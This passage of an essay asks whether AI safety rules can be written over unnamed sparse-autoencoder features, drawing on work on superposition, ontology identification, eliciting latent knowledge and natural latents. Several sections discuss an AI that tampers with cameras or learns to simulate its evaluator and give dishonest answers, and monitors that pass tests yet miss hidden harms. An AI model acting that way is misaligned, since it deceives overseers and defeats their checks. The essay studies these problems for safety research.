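# Can safety rules for AI be written over learned features that have no human name?

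## Features, dictionaries and safety rules

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose internal numbers are learned from examples. During training, a language model develops internal categories for the text it processes. Nobody chooses these categories, and they don't come with names. Researchers can now extract thousands of them from a model, and millions from the largest models, using methods that need no human labels.

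Such categories seem useful for writing safety rules. If a certain pattern inside a model goes along with harmful behaviour, an operator could watch for the pattern and step in when it appears. The usual plan is to find out what each category means in English, then write the rule about that meaning. The translation may not be necessary, because a rule of this kind is arithmetic on a list of numbers, which can be done without naming them. But somebody still has to decide which numbers indicate harmful behaviour, and without names they need another basis for that decision.

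### Why single neurons are the wrong unit

A network processes an input layer by layer, computing a list of numbers called the activation at each one. The main list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small language model popular in research, and is much longer in large models. Each position in the list is roughly a neuron.

Most neurons in language models don't stand for a single concept, though some in image models do, such as those that respond to curves and little else. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a language-model neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A rule that stopped the model whenever this neuron was active would often stop it on harmless text.

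One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest.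 When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them.

Crowding is only one reason a neuron may respond to several features. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with a single neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each associated with a different next word. The prediction loss (lower is better) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires on two. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a neuron that fires on two features even where nothing forces features to overlap.

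### The sparse autoencoder

If the useful units are directions, someone has to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation of the larger model from a few features. It has two halves. The encoder reads an activation x and computes a strength for every feature; the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

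z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here z is the list of strengths, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and the columns of D are the feature directions. Training sets W, D and the constants b and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The full set of features for one layer is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

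In this invented example, there are five features, the activation is (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), and b and c are zero. The encoder scores each feature by multiplying its direction by the activation entry by entry and adding the products. The last column keeps only the two highest scores.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
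| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.36 | 0 |

The decoder then computes 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1), which gives back (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) exactly, so two features are enough to describe the values of all three neurons. The first neuron is part of features 1, 3 and 4, so its value alone does not show which of them are active.

Training needs a score to improve, and part of that score is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between x and x̂. On its own this would not produce sparse strengths. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, added an L1 penalty, a small multiple λ of the sum of all strengths:

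loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain. With λ = 0.1, the perfect reconstruction above has a loss of 0.25, all from the penalty. Lowering both strengths by 0.05 makes the reconstruction slightly wrong but reduces the total loss to 0.245, so training favours strengths that are too small. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with TopK, the method in the table, which keeps the k largest strengths, sets the others to zero, and trains on the reconstruction loss alone.

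Gated SAEs determine whether a feature is present separately from how strong it is. JumpReLU learns a cut-off for activity, and BatchTopK sets the total number of active features for a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more of them. These choices affect which features an SAE finds. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a test on synthetic data with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k at 20 and only 23.4% with k at 50.

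A dictionary also misses some of the information in a model's activations. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

### Names come afterwards

The result is a numbered list of directions without names. There are far too many for people to read, so language models do most of the naming. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of text (words or pieces of words) through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second language model 40 short passages that activated it, with the relevant tokens marked, and asked for a brief description. To score the descriptions, they gave each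 one to another model, which had to tell activating passages from others ("detection") or judge whether the right tokens were marked ("fuzzing"). Writing the descriptions would cost about $200 per million features, though scoring them costs much more.

The labels vary in accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues print the labels for the first five features in one of their dictionaries, each with a score for how well it predicts the feature's activity. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scores 0.55, while "Actions performed by a subject or object" scores −0.11, worse than a label with no predictive value. Labels also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an explanation that covered every "stop" still earned a high score. A safety rule based on that explanation could confuse a refusal with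 an order. One description can also fit several unrelated features, which Lamsiyah and colleagues list among the problems a serious test should look for.

Labelling has since become more elaborate. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that propose a label, test it and refine it in a loop. Better tools do not remove a concern raised in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Interpreters who explain a feature from the examples that activate it most may read familiar human ideas into a model that uses unfamiliar ones.

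### The hope of a complete list

Labels mattered so much because people hoped to list every feature in a model and check safety properties against the list. Cunningham and colleagues call this approach "enumerative safety". Elhage and colleagues called it the most promising path they saw to showing that a network will not do certain harmful things, or to catching problems nobody had thought of. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gave "a model will never lie" as the sort of claim one would like to make, but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

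From the start, Elhage and colleagues hoped for statements such as "no deception feature takes part in these particular computations". They did not expect to find a safe model with no deception feature, because a model that knows about the world has to represent deception to understand a novel or a fraud trial.

That still requires a complete list of features, and someone who can tell which ones concern deception. Both requirements have drawn criticism. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that this hope seems to assume there is a single correct way to divide a network into features. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the strong versions of this view are probably false, and that the strategy of checking every feature depends on one of them.

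### Three senses of "unnamed"

An unnamed feature, in the broadest sense, is any feature that someone uses without a human-language label, whether or not a label could be found. This definition covers three different situations.

Often a feature has not yet been named, though the concept behind it may be ordinary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a researcher who knows what surprise is but did not know beforehand that it predicts clicks on a headline. They argue that SAEs are most useful in this situation. When the concept is known in advance, simpler methods tend to do as well or better. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did not beat classifiers built directly on the model's activations. The case for using a dictionary in a safety rule is therefore weak if the operator can already say what to look for and has examples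 of it.

Other features are *nameable only by a long description*. One of Cunningham's first five features responds to the number 5 and also, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. Sometimes the description is long only because it covers the text that activates the feature instead of the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that has no simple description based on the text that activates it, but that makes the model produce words about reputation.

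A feature may also *match no human concept*. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to define a feature as something people can understand, because a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. A feature can leave this category once people come to understand it. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms, a method the researchers studying it understood only in retrospect.

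A feature may get a bad label score because its concept is alien or merely complicated, because the labelling model is weak, or because the feature is an accident of how the SAE was trained. The score alone can't distinguish these causes. Writing a rule without a name saves some money when the feature just hasn't been named yet, but it is the only option when the feature matches no human concept. Most of the philosophical interest is in the second case.

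### What a safety rule consists of

A safety rule tests a model's inputs, internal state or outputs and specifies a response when the test score crosses a threshold. "If feature 5 is present with a strength above 0.8, halt the output and call a person" is a complete rule, even without a description of what feature 5 means. The response can also change the activation itself. In the example above, subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) removes feature 1 and leaves an activation of (0, 0, 0.5). Before setting a threshold, researchers often evaluate the test using AUROC, the chance that the test scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

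Somebody chose feature 5, though, and a high AUROC presupposes that somebody has sorted the cases into bad and good. Human judgement can enter in at least four places:

- **A name.** A person reads the label "instructions for making poison" and decides that the feature is dangerous.
- **Labelled outcomes.** People mark past cases as harmful or harmless, and a program looks for features that predict the marks. Nobody needs to understand the features, but people do need to recognise the harm when they see it.
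- **A trusted set.** People pick out a collection of inputs on which the model behaves acceptably, and the rule reacts to feature patterns that are rare or absent there. This requires no examples of harm, but whatever slips into the collection counts as normal from then on.
- **A reference example.** People supply one or a few specimens of what they want or want to avoid, and the rule measures how similar a new activation is to them, for instance by cosine similarity.

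The choice of threshold is a judgement as well, since it trades missed harms against false alarms.

Whether any of these can replace a name depends on what the rule has to do. Five requirements seem reasonable, and rules written over named features do not automatically meet them either.

1. **The rule keeps referring to the same thing.** "Feature 5" is a position in one particular dictionary. If someone trains the dictionary again, the numbering changes and the feature may have no counterpart. Paulo and Belrose count two features as the same if they are each other's match and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder, a test that many features fail when only the random starting point of training differs.

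2. **It covers the harm.** A rule over features cannot react to anything the dictionary leaves out. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data have one. Anyone who used the wrong dictionary would be looking for a feature that isn't there.

3. **It tracks what people care about.** A feature may go along with harm in every case anyone has tested and part from it in new ones. Finding what our own concepts correspond to inside another agent's set of concepts is a problem in its own right, known as ontology identification.

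4. **It can be enforced.** The test has to run while the model is working, and the response has to change what the model does. Deleting a feature may achieve nothing if the network has a second route to the same behaviour, which Lamsiyah and colleagues note can happen even when the model really does use the feature.

5. **Someone can check it.** A label gives an outsider something to dispute. Without one, the outsider has to rely on fresh test cases and on experiments that change the feature and observe the result, and both can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that altered a model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using at all. Handing the checking to another AI system raises the question that troubled Olah, which is whether one should trust the auditor.

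## Arguments from mismatched concepts

Researchers worried about translating goals from one set of concepts to another well before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world, and programmers usually state its goal in those concepts. If the agent later adopts a better ontology, the goal may refer to things that the new ontology doesn't include.

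De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, so it can no longer work out how good a situation is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Programmers could avoid it by defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same when the agent changes its physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what happens in the world, and an agent might manipulate a signal that only stands in for it.

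### Carrying a goal across without names

De Blanc instead keeps the old goal and adds a translation. A utility function U gives each state of the old ontology a number for how good it is. A map φ (phi) takes each state of the new ontology to the old one, so applying φ and then U, written U∘φ, gives each new state a number too. Because a new state may not match exactly one old state, φ can spread it over several, with weights that add up to 1.

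An agent might represent a chemical tank as either sound, with a utility of 10, or leaking, with a utility of 0. The agent sees only a warning lamp, which is on 10% of the time when the tank is sound and 90% of the time when it leaks. The agent then learns a more accurate model with three states, A, B and C, in which the lamp is on 10%, 30% and 90% of the time. A matches "sound" and C matches "leaking". B matches a mixture of the two with weight p on "sound", where 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.3, so p = 0.75.

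| New state | Lamp on | Weight on "sound" | Weight on "leaking" | Utility under U∘φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 30% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| C | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This version compares only what the agent sees. De Blanc's full method also compares how states change when the agent acts. It uses φ and a second map in the opposite direction to measure how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. For each model, it translates a state into the other ontology, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the first model's own prediction. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

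The calculation doesn't use the names of the states. De Blanc requires this because a learned model's states have arbitrary labels, and two models that differ only in their labels make the same predictions, so they should lead to the same goal. The translation does depend on the inputs and outputs, whose meanings stay fixed because de Blanc assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors throughout. If "on" and "off" had no fixed meaning for the lamp, the numbers above would fit equally well with A as the leaking state and C as the sound one.

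De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers that it has five. The best of ten searches produced a map that matched each old end to the corresponding new end and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The translated goal assigned a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect. If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second of the four squares, the same map would have assigned 1 to the second of the five and about 0.5 to the third, even though nobody had decided that the middle square was half as good.

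The method is ad hoc by de Blanc's own account, covers only models with a finite list of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. Still, it can translate a goal into an ontology whose states have no names. It relies on human judgement only at the start, when a programmer interprets the old states and gives each a number. Nobody has written down the human ontology as a finite list of states, so a rule about a language model has no such starting point.

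### Diamonds and ghosts

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the problem with the task of specifying an agent that turns as much matter as possible into diamond, given practically unlimited computing power. The goal seems easy to define and free of complicated human values, since diamond is carbon in which every atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. A companion article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, *Ontology identification problem*, describes two obstacles. The programmers may be wrong about what diamonds ultimately consist of, or they may know exactly but not know how to find diamonds inside the agent's model of the world. Anyone who looks for "harm" in a dictionary of unnamed features faces the second obstacle.

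The article uses the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be producing its inputs. Programmers understand what such a program outputs, because the output has to match the picture from a webcam, but they have no general way to count diamonds from the program's inner workings. If they force the agent to use a representation they can read, in which the world consists of classical atoms and carbon is type 6, they can count the type-6 atoms that bond to four others. But the real universe isn't made of classical atoms, so the simplest remaining explanation for the webcam picture is a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. The programmers could read the agent's rule, but the agent would follow it by trying to make diamonds in the imaginary universe around that computer, which has nothing to do with real diamonds.

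A commenter on the article objects that the example is misleading because it encourages people to write a goal into a hand-made model of the world, which everyone agrees won't work for real values. If an agent instead learned from observation what a word refers to, the commenter argues, it could use the same method again after its model changed. This is a good argument against hand-coding, but the alternative depends entirely on how well an agent can learn human concepts from observations and examples.

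*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why it is hard even to define a match between a person's concepts and an AI's. A *latent variable* is something that a model infers instead of observing directly. Trees and other people's happiness are latent variables for us, since our eyes only receive light. People value these things themselves, not their estimates of them. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy, even if they never find out whether the friend is. But the variable belongs to that person's model of the world and may correspond to nothing outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that used this person's model would make bad predictions, but a better model might contain nothing for the person's values to apply to.

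The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in our own model, and what "correspond" should mean. Wentworth thinks that some cases have no solution and others probably do. "Tree" refers to a pattern that helps anyone predict things, so an alien would probably recognise it too. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to make this hope precise. Watching what people do would not be enough to solve the problem, because a person's choices don't show how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect.

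### One reporter translates, another imitates

The best-known version of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor takes a planned series of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plans that look good. Some plans look good because they would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor's internal state has to reflect the tampering in some way, or its prediction of the video would be wrong.

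The proposal is to train a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. They want a *direct translator*, which computes the value of each human concept from the predictor's variables. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether that counts as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". But training could also produce a *human simulator*, which ignores most of the internal state and predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in every training case, but they give different answers when a plan fools the person watching the video. If the people who label the cases ever make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces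 those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues considered many ways of favouring the translator. One was to penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of a person while a translator only needs to look things up. But if the predictor's ontology is large and alien enough, the translator becomes the more complicated one. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. These are worst-case objections. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training would produce a simulator.

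In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about part of the problem, using a causal diagram of the AI, its environment and the person who evaluates its answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, then every AI that does as well as possible is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that doesn't favour one equally capable AI over another may still produce a simulator. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers share the same variables, so even a complete solution to concept mismatch would not solve this problem.

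The theorem might not apply to a training method that also examines how the AI computes its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a source of feedback. Rules over learned features examine the inside of a model. But if people choose the features only by how well they match labelled outcomes, they have no basis for preferring a feature that tracks the truth over one that tracks the labeller's opinion.

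### What follows from a mismatch

Even if a model's concepts differ from ours, it may still be possible to write a safety rule over them. Suppose that what people call harm occurs when feature 2 is present without feature 9, or when feature 4 is unusually strong. None of the three features matches the concept of harm, but a rule that combines them would catch every case. Some such rule exists whenever situations that people would judge differently also produce different activations. If a harmful and a harmless situation produce the same activation, no rule over that layer can separate them, whether or not the features have names.

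A rule can be useful even when the human concept is mistaken. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party. If they caught flu from each other, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the pattern that people use the word to describe has a real cause. If someone poisoned them, it should say that miasma was absent. This works even if the AI has no concept of miasma and the people have no concept of a virus.

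Mismatch makes the right rule harder to find, and perhaps very long. The difficulty depends on the kind of mismatch. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 thesis from the University of Tartu, uses "ontology identification" as an umbrella term for problems of differing difficulty. In some, one ontology describes the same things as the other in more detail. In others, the two ontologies have no common measure, or the meaning of a goal depends on its social context. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's way of thinking isn't simply more detailed or more abstract than ours and may have no short explanation. An operator could then have a rule that works but be unable to explain why it works or distinguish it from one that will later fail.

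Conversely, a rule can be written and pass its tests without protecting what we value. Suppose the vault's owner has 1,000 recordings, and viewers correctly mark 100 of them as thefts and the rest as safe. Feature P is active when the diamond is gone. Feature Q is active when a viewer would notice that it is gone. Both features have an AUROC of 1. Fifty more recordings then arrive in which a thief has left a flawless fake. P is active in all fifty and Q in none, but the viewers mark all fifty as safe. Measured against the viewers' labels, with ties counted as half, P now scores 0.97 and Q still scores 1, so the owner would keep the rule based on Q, which missed all fifty new thefts.

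English names wouldn't necessarily have helped. Someone who described P and Q from the first thousand recordings would have called both "the diamond has been stolen". Better labels would help, and so would staging a hidden theft as an experiment, because the owner would then know what happened without relying on the viewers' opinion.

The same gap appears in Wentworth's example of an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low rankings to worlds with pictures of mass graves, and the AI learns to prefer worlds in which mass killings stay out of the news. State B of the tank has a similar problem, because its value of 7.5 is a by-product of predicting a lamp. The value should be 10 if B is a sound tank with a faulty lamp, and 0 if it is a slow leak that the lamp often misses. The map can be as accurate as the available observations allow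 and still give the wrong value, because the distinction that matters to people never affected the fit.

### Where would the information about our values come from?

A stronger argument concerns attempts to automate the whole search. An automated ontology identifier would take a predictor and people's answers for some easy cases, and return a reporter that answers one question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The reporter must be *conservative*, meaning it never outputs yes when the correct answer is no, and *helpful*, meaning it outputs yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

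These requirements seem modest, but they let people expand the easy set repeatedly. Every "yes" is correct, so people can add the newly approved cases to the set, train another predictor, and run the identifier again. If a suitable predictor is always available and the process runs to its end, the final collection of reporters answers every case correctly, however unfamiliar.

Some unfamiliar cases require a decision about what the concept should cover. Arbital's article on ontology identification asks whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon for an agent whose goal is to make diamonds. Knowing the chemistry doesn't settle whether the difference matters. The definition in *Diamond maximizer* accepts any number of neutrons, but only because its author chose that in advance. The ontology identification article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee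 is a person. We may know everything relevant about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee.

The easy cases contained only factual questions, such as where a diamond is. If the finished system extends our concepts the way we would want, it has information about our values that nobody put into the examples. Programming it to stop before it has to extend a concept doesn't remove the need for that information, because it would have to recognise which changes would make us reconsider the concept, and that also depends on what we value.

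This argument is a serious challenge, but it doesn't prove that such an identifier is impossible. Nobody has derived a contradiction from the identifier's existence, and the chain may stop long before it covers everything. The argument also assumes that every case has a right answer and that the identifier never gives a false positive, which together amount to assuming most of the missing information. The argument is more useful as a test for proposals. If a method is supposed to extend a few neutral examples safely to new situations, its designers should be able to explain how it determines which differences matter. For a rule over unnamed features, the features themselves can't provide this information, because they come from training a small network to reconstruct activations.

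### Prohibitions may need less

But a safety rule can leave strange cases undecided, and the operator can treat "undecided" as "no". Christiano and colleagues take this view when they restrict themselves to "narrow" elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. They think that if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. An AI that avoids such situations never has to resolve them, just as someone guarding an ordinary diamond can refuse every plan that would alter its atoms.

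Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes how to learn a rule of this sort from examples. A person accepts the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which also accepts −1 and numbers of astronomical size. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" accepts only nine numbers, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" only seven. A conservative learner looks for a fairly simple rule that accepts as little as possible, in the hope that people won't have to think of every danger. If someone shows an AI five good burritos, none of them poisoned, a narrow enough rule will exclude poisoned ones even though nobody mentioned poison.

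Another way to be conservative is to accept that nobody knows which interpretation of a rule is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if it is too likely to violate *any* plausible interpretation of the safety specification. If the limit were 2% and an action's chances of violating three interpretations were 0.1%, 0.4% and 3%, the guardrail would block it, even though the average is below the limit. The vault's owner could do much the same with unnamed features. An alarm that sounds when either P or Q is active would have caught all fifty hidden thefts, even if nobody knew which feature was which.

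This seems to me the strongest reply.

This approach works only if P is among the candidates, and every extra candidate adds false alarms. If twenty features each fire by mistake in 1% of harmless cases, independently of one another, together they would block about 18% of those cases.

Conservative rules also need a measure of similarity, and choosing one requires information about values. Two burritos can look identical when only one is poisonous, so Arbital's article proposes that the boundary cover the causes of what the AI sees rather than the images themselves. In a learned dictionary, similarity depends on the features that training happened to produce, and a fatal change may move an activation much less than a harmless one. Anomaly detection, which raises an alarm when activations look unlike those in a trusted set, avoids translation but depends on the same measure of similarity.

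The article adds that a powerful optimiser may find the rare dangerous case that a narrow rule still allows. It suggests flagging unusual steps for a person to check, which helps only if the person can recognise the danger. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues don't expect narrow elicitation to report tiny machines in someone's brain whose influence looks random to an observer, and they treat subtle manipulation as a separate problem.

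Finally, "when in doubt, stop" assumes that stopping is safe. That is often reasonable for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but less so for the vault, where a thief could get in by doing something strange enough to make the security system shut down. People have to decide what the system should do when it is uncertain, since they can't derive the answer by analyzing its features.

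## Theorems on when hidden concepts can be translated or recovered

De Blanc's method searches for a translation between two ontologies without guaranteeing that a good one exists. Later theorems give conditions under which one must exist, which are relevant to whether a rule over a model's own variables can capture a human concept at all. Other theorems give conditions under which two dictionaries trained on the same model must contain the same features. These are relevant to whether "feature 5" belongs to the model or is an accident of one dictionary's training.

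### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to everything they might observe but explain it with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers. She wants this to hold whatever variables Bob uses, and she can't ask him what he calls them.

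Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable *mediates* between the parts if the parts are independent once its value is known. The bias of a loaded die mediates between earlier and later rolls, because earlier rolls help predict later ones only by revealing the bias. A latent variable is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to work out its value. The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across a photograph of it, since almost any small patch of the bicycle shows the colour.

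A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas that has settled in a container comes close. It is redundant because any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature. It also mediates, because someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one chunk by studying the molecules in a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that a mediator M determines every redundant variable R. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. We can compute R from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Given the value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent too. If more than one answer were still possible, they would sometimes differ, as two coin tosses do. They never differ, so each value of M leaves only one possible value of R.

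The theorem also works when the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂, someone who knows M has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty left about R.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The majority side of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. The exceptions are coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so for about 6% of possible coins, one batch's majority doesn't reliably predict the other's. Carol has about 1 bit of uncertainty for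 those coins and almost none for the rest, which averages to roughly 0.06 bits (0.058 exactly). By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority side.

Alice has her guarantee if her latent variable is natural. Natural variables are redundant, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's variable mediates, so his determines hers. They also prove that the guarantee requires redundancy. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ trivially mediates: once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also choose X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ alone too, which is what redundancy requires.

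The guarantee holds in only one direction, so Bob's variable may contain much that Alice's does not. The two variables carry the same information under different labels only if both are natural.

For a safety rule, Alice would be a person and Bob a language model. X₁ and X₂ could be the two halves of a text. The model's predictions about the second half can depend on the first only through the internal state it carries forward, so everything in that state, taken together, mediates between the halves. If a human concept is natural over the two halves, and the person and the model make the same predictions, then some function of the model's internal state gives the value of the concept, without anyone having to name the parts of that state.

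However, the function might use every layer and thousands of features, and the theorem gives no method for finding it. Redundancy helps a little, because people can read the concept's value from one half of the text and use it as a label when they fit the function. Human judgement then enters through labelled outcomes.

### Where the assumptions give way

People and advanced AI systems don't make the same predictions, and translation matters most where the AI predicts better. The theorem requires them to agree only about the chosen observables, which is easier to achieve. But rough agreement may not be enough, as an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows. Suppose Alice thinks that Carol's coin has an unknown bias, while Bob is almost sure that it is fair and gives Alice's theory a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence from Alice's predictions to Bob's, a standard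 measure of the gap between them, is then at most 50 bits, or 0.025 bits per flip. For Alice, the bias is a natural latent that links two batches of flips. For Bob, the batches are almost independent, so there is almost nothing to translate the bias into. This sensitivity may be appropriate, since one short experimental result can also change which concepts a scientist needs.

Neural networks show a similar effect. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for one class of models, that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions doesn't guarantee similar internal representations. "Similar" here means that a simple linear map connects the representations, a stricter condition than Wentworth and Lorell's. The paper also reports dissimilar representations in networks that did about equally well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.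 Closeness by a different measure of distance between predictions does guarantee similarity, and wider networks were closer by that measure in tests on synthetic data.

Someone also has to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. A single dog reveals little about dogs in general, so the general properties of dogs are not redundant across single dogs. An earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, avoids this problem by comparing random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs. Wentworth and Lorell likewise get much better bounds by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations. Good divisions are fairly obvious for gas or dice, but there is no standard way to divide a conversation.

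For many ways of dividing a system into parts, no natural latent exists. An exact natural latent must be something that each part alone determines with certainty, and it must account for the whole connection between the parts. The heights of fathers and their adult sons have no exact natural latent, because each height helps to predict the other but neither alone determines any interesting fact about the pair with certainty. Deception is also an unpromising candidate, because people can't detect a successful lie from what the liar shows them.

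A less obvious weakness of the approximate version of the theorem is that a translation can be accurate on average and still fail in every case of a rare kind. In a variation on the diamond vault, a camera (X₁) and a set of scales (X₂) monitor the vault. On half of all days the owner has taken the diamond out, and both instruments show this. On 1 in 1,000 of the days when the camera shows a diamond, it is really a fake, which only the scales reveal. "The diamond is there" is then very close to redundant, because the scales determine it and the camera leaves only about 0.006 bits of uncertainty out of 1. Bob can satisfy the theorem's assumptions by using the camera's picture as his latent variable. The translation from his variable to Alice's is then very accurate on average but misses every fake.

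Safety rules exist largely for rare cases like these fakes, which hardly affect an average measured in bits. An operator would need a separate bound on the error in the dangerous cases, and someone would have to identify those cases first.

### One dictionary, two descriptions

An operator who has found a useful feature faces the narrower question of whether it would appear again if someone retrained the SAE on the same model and data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) splits this question into whether the data determine the dictionary and whether a fixed dictionary determines the *code*, the list of feature strengths for a given input.

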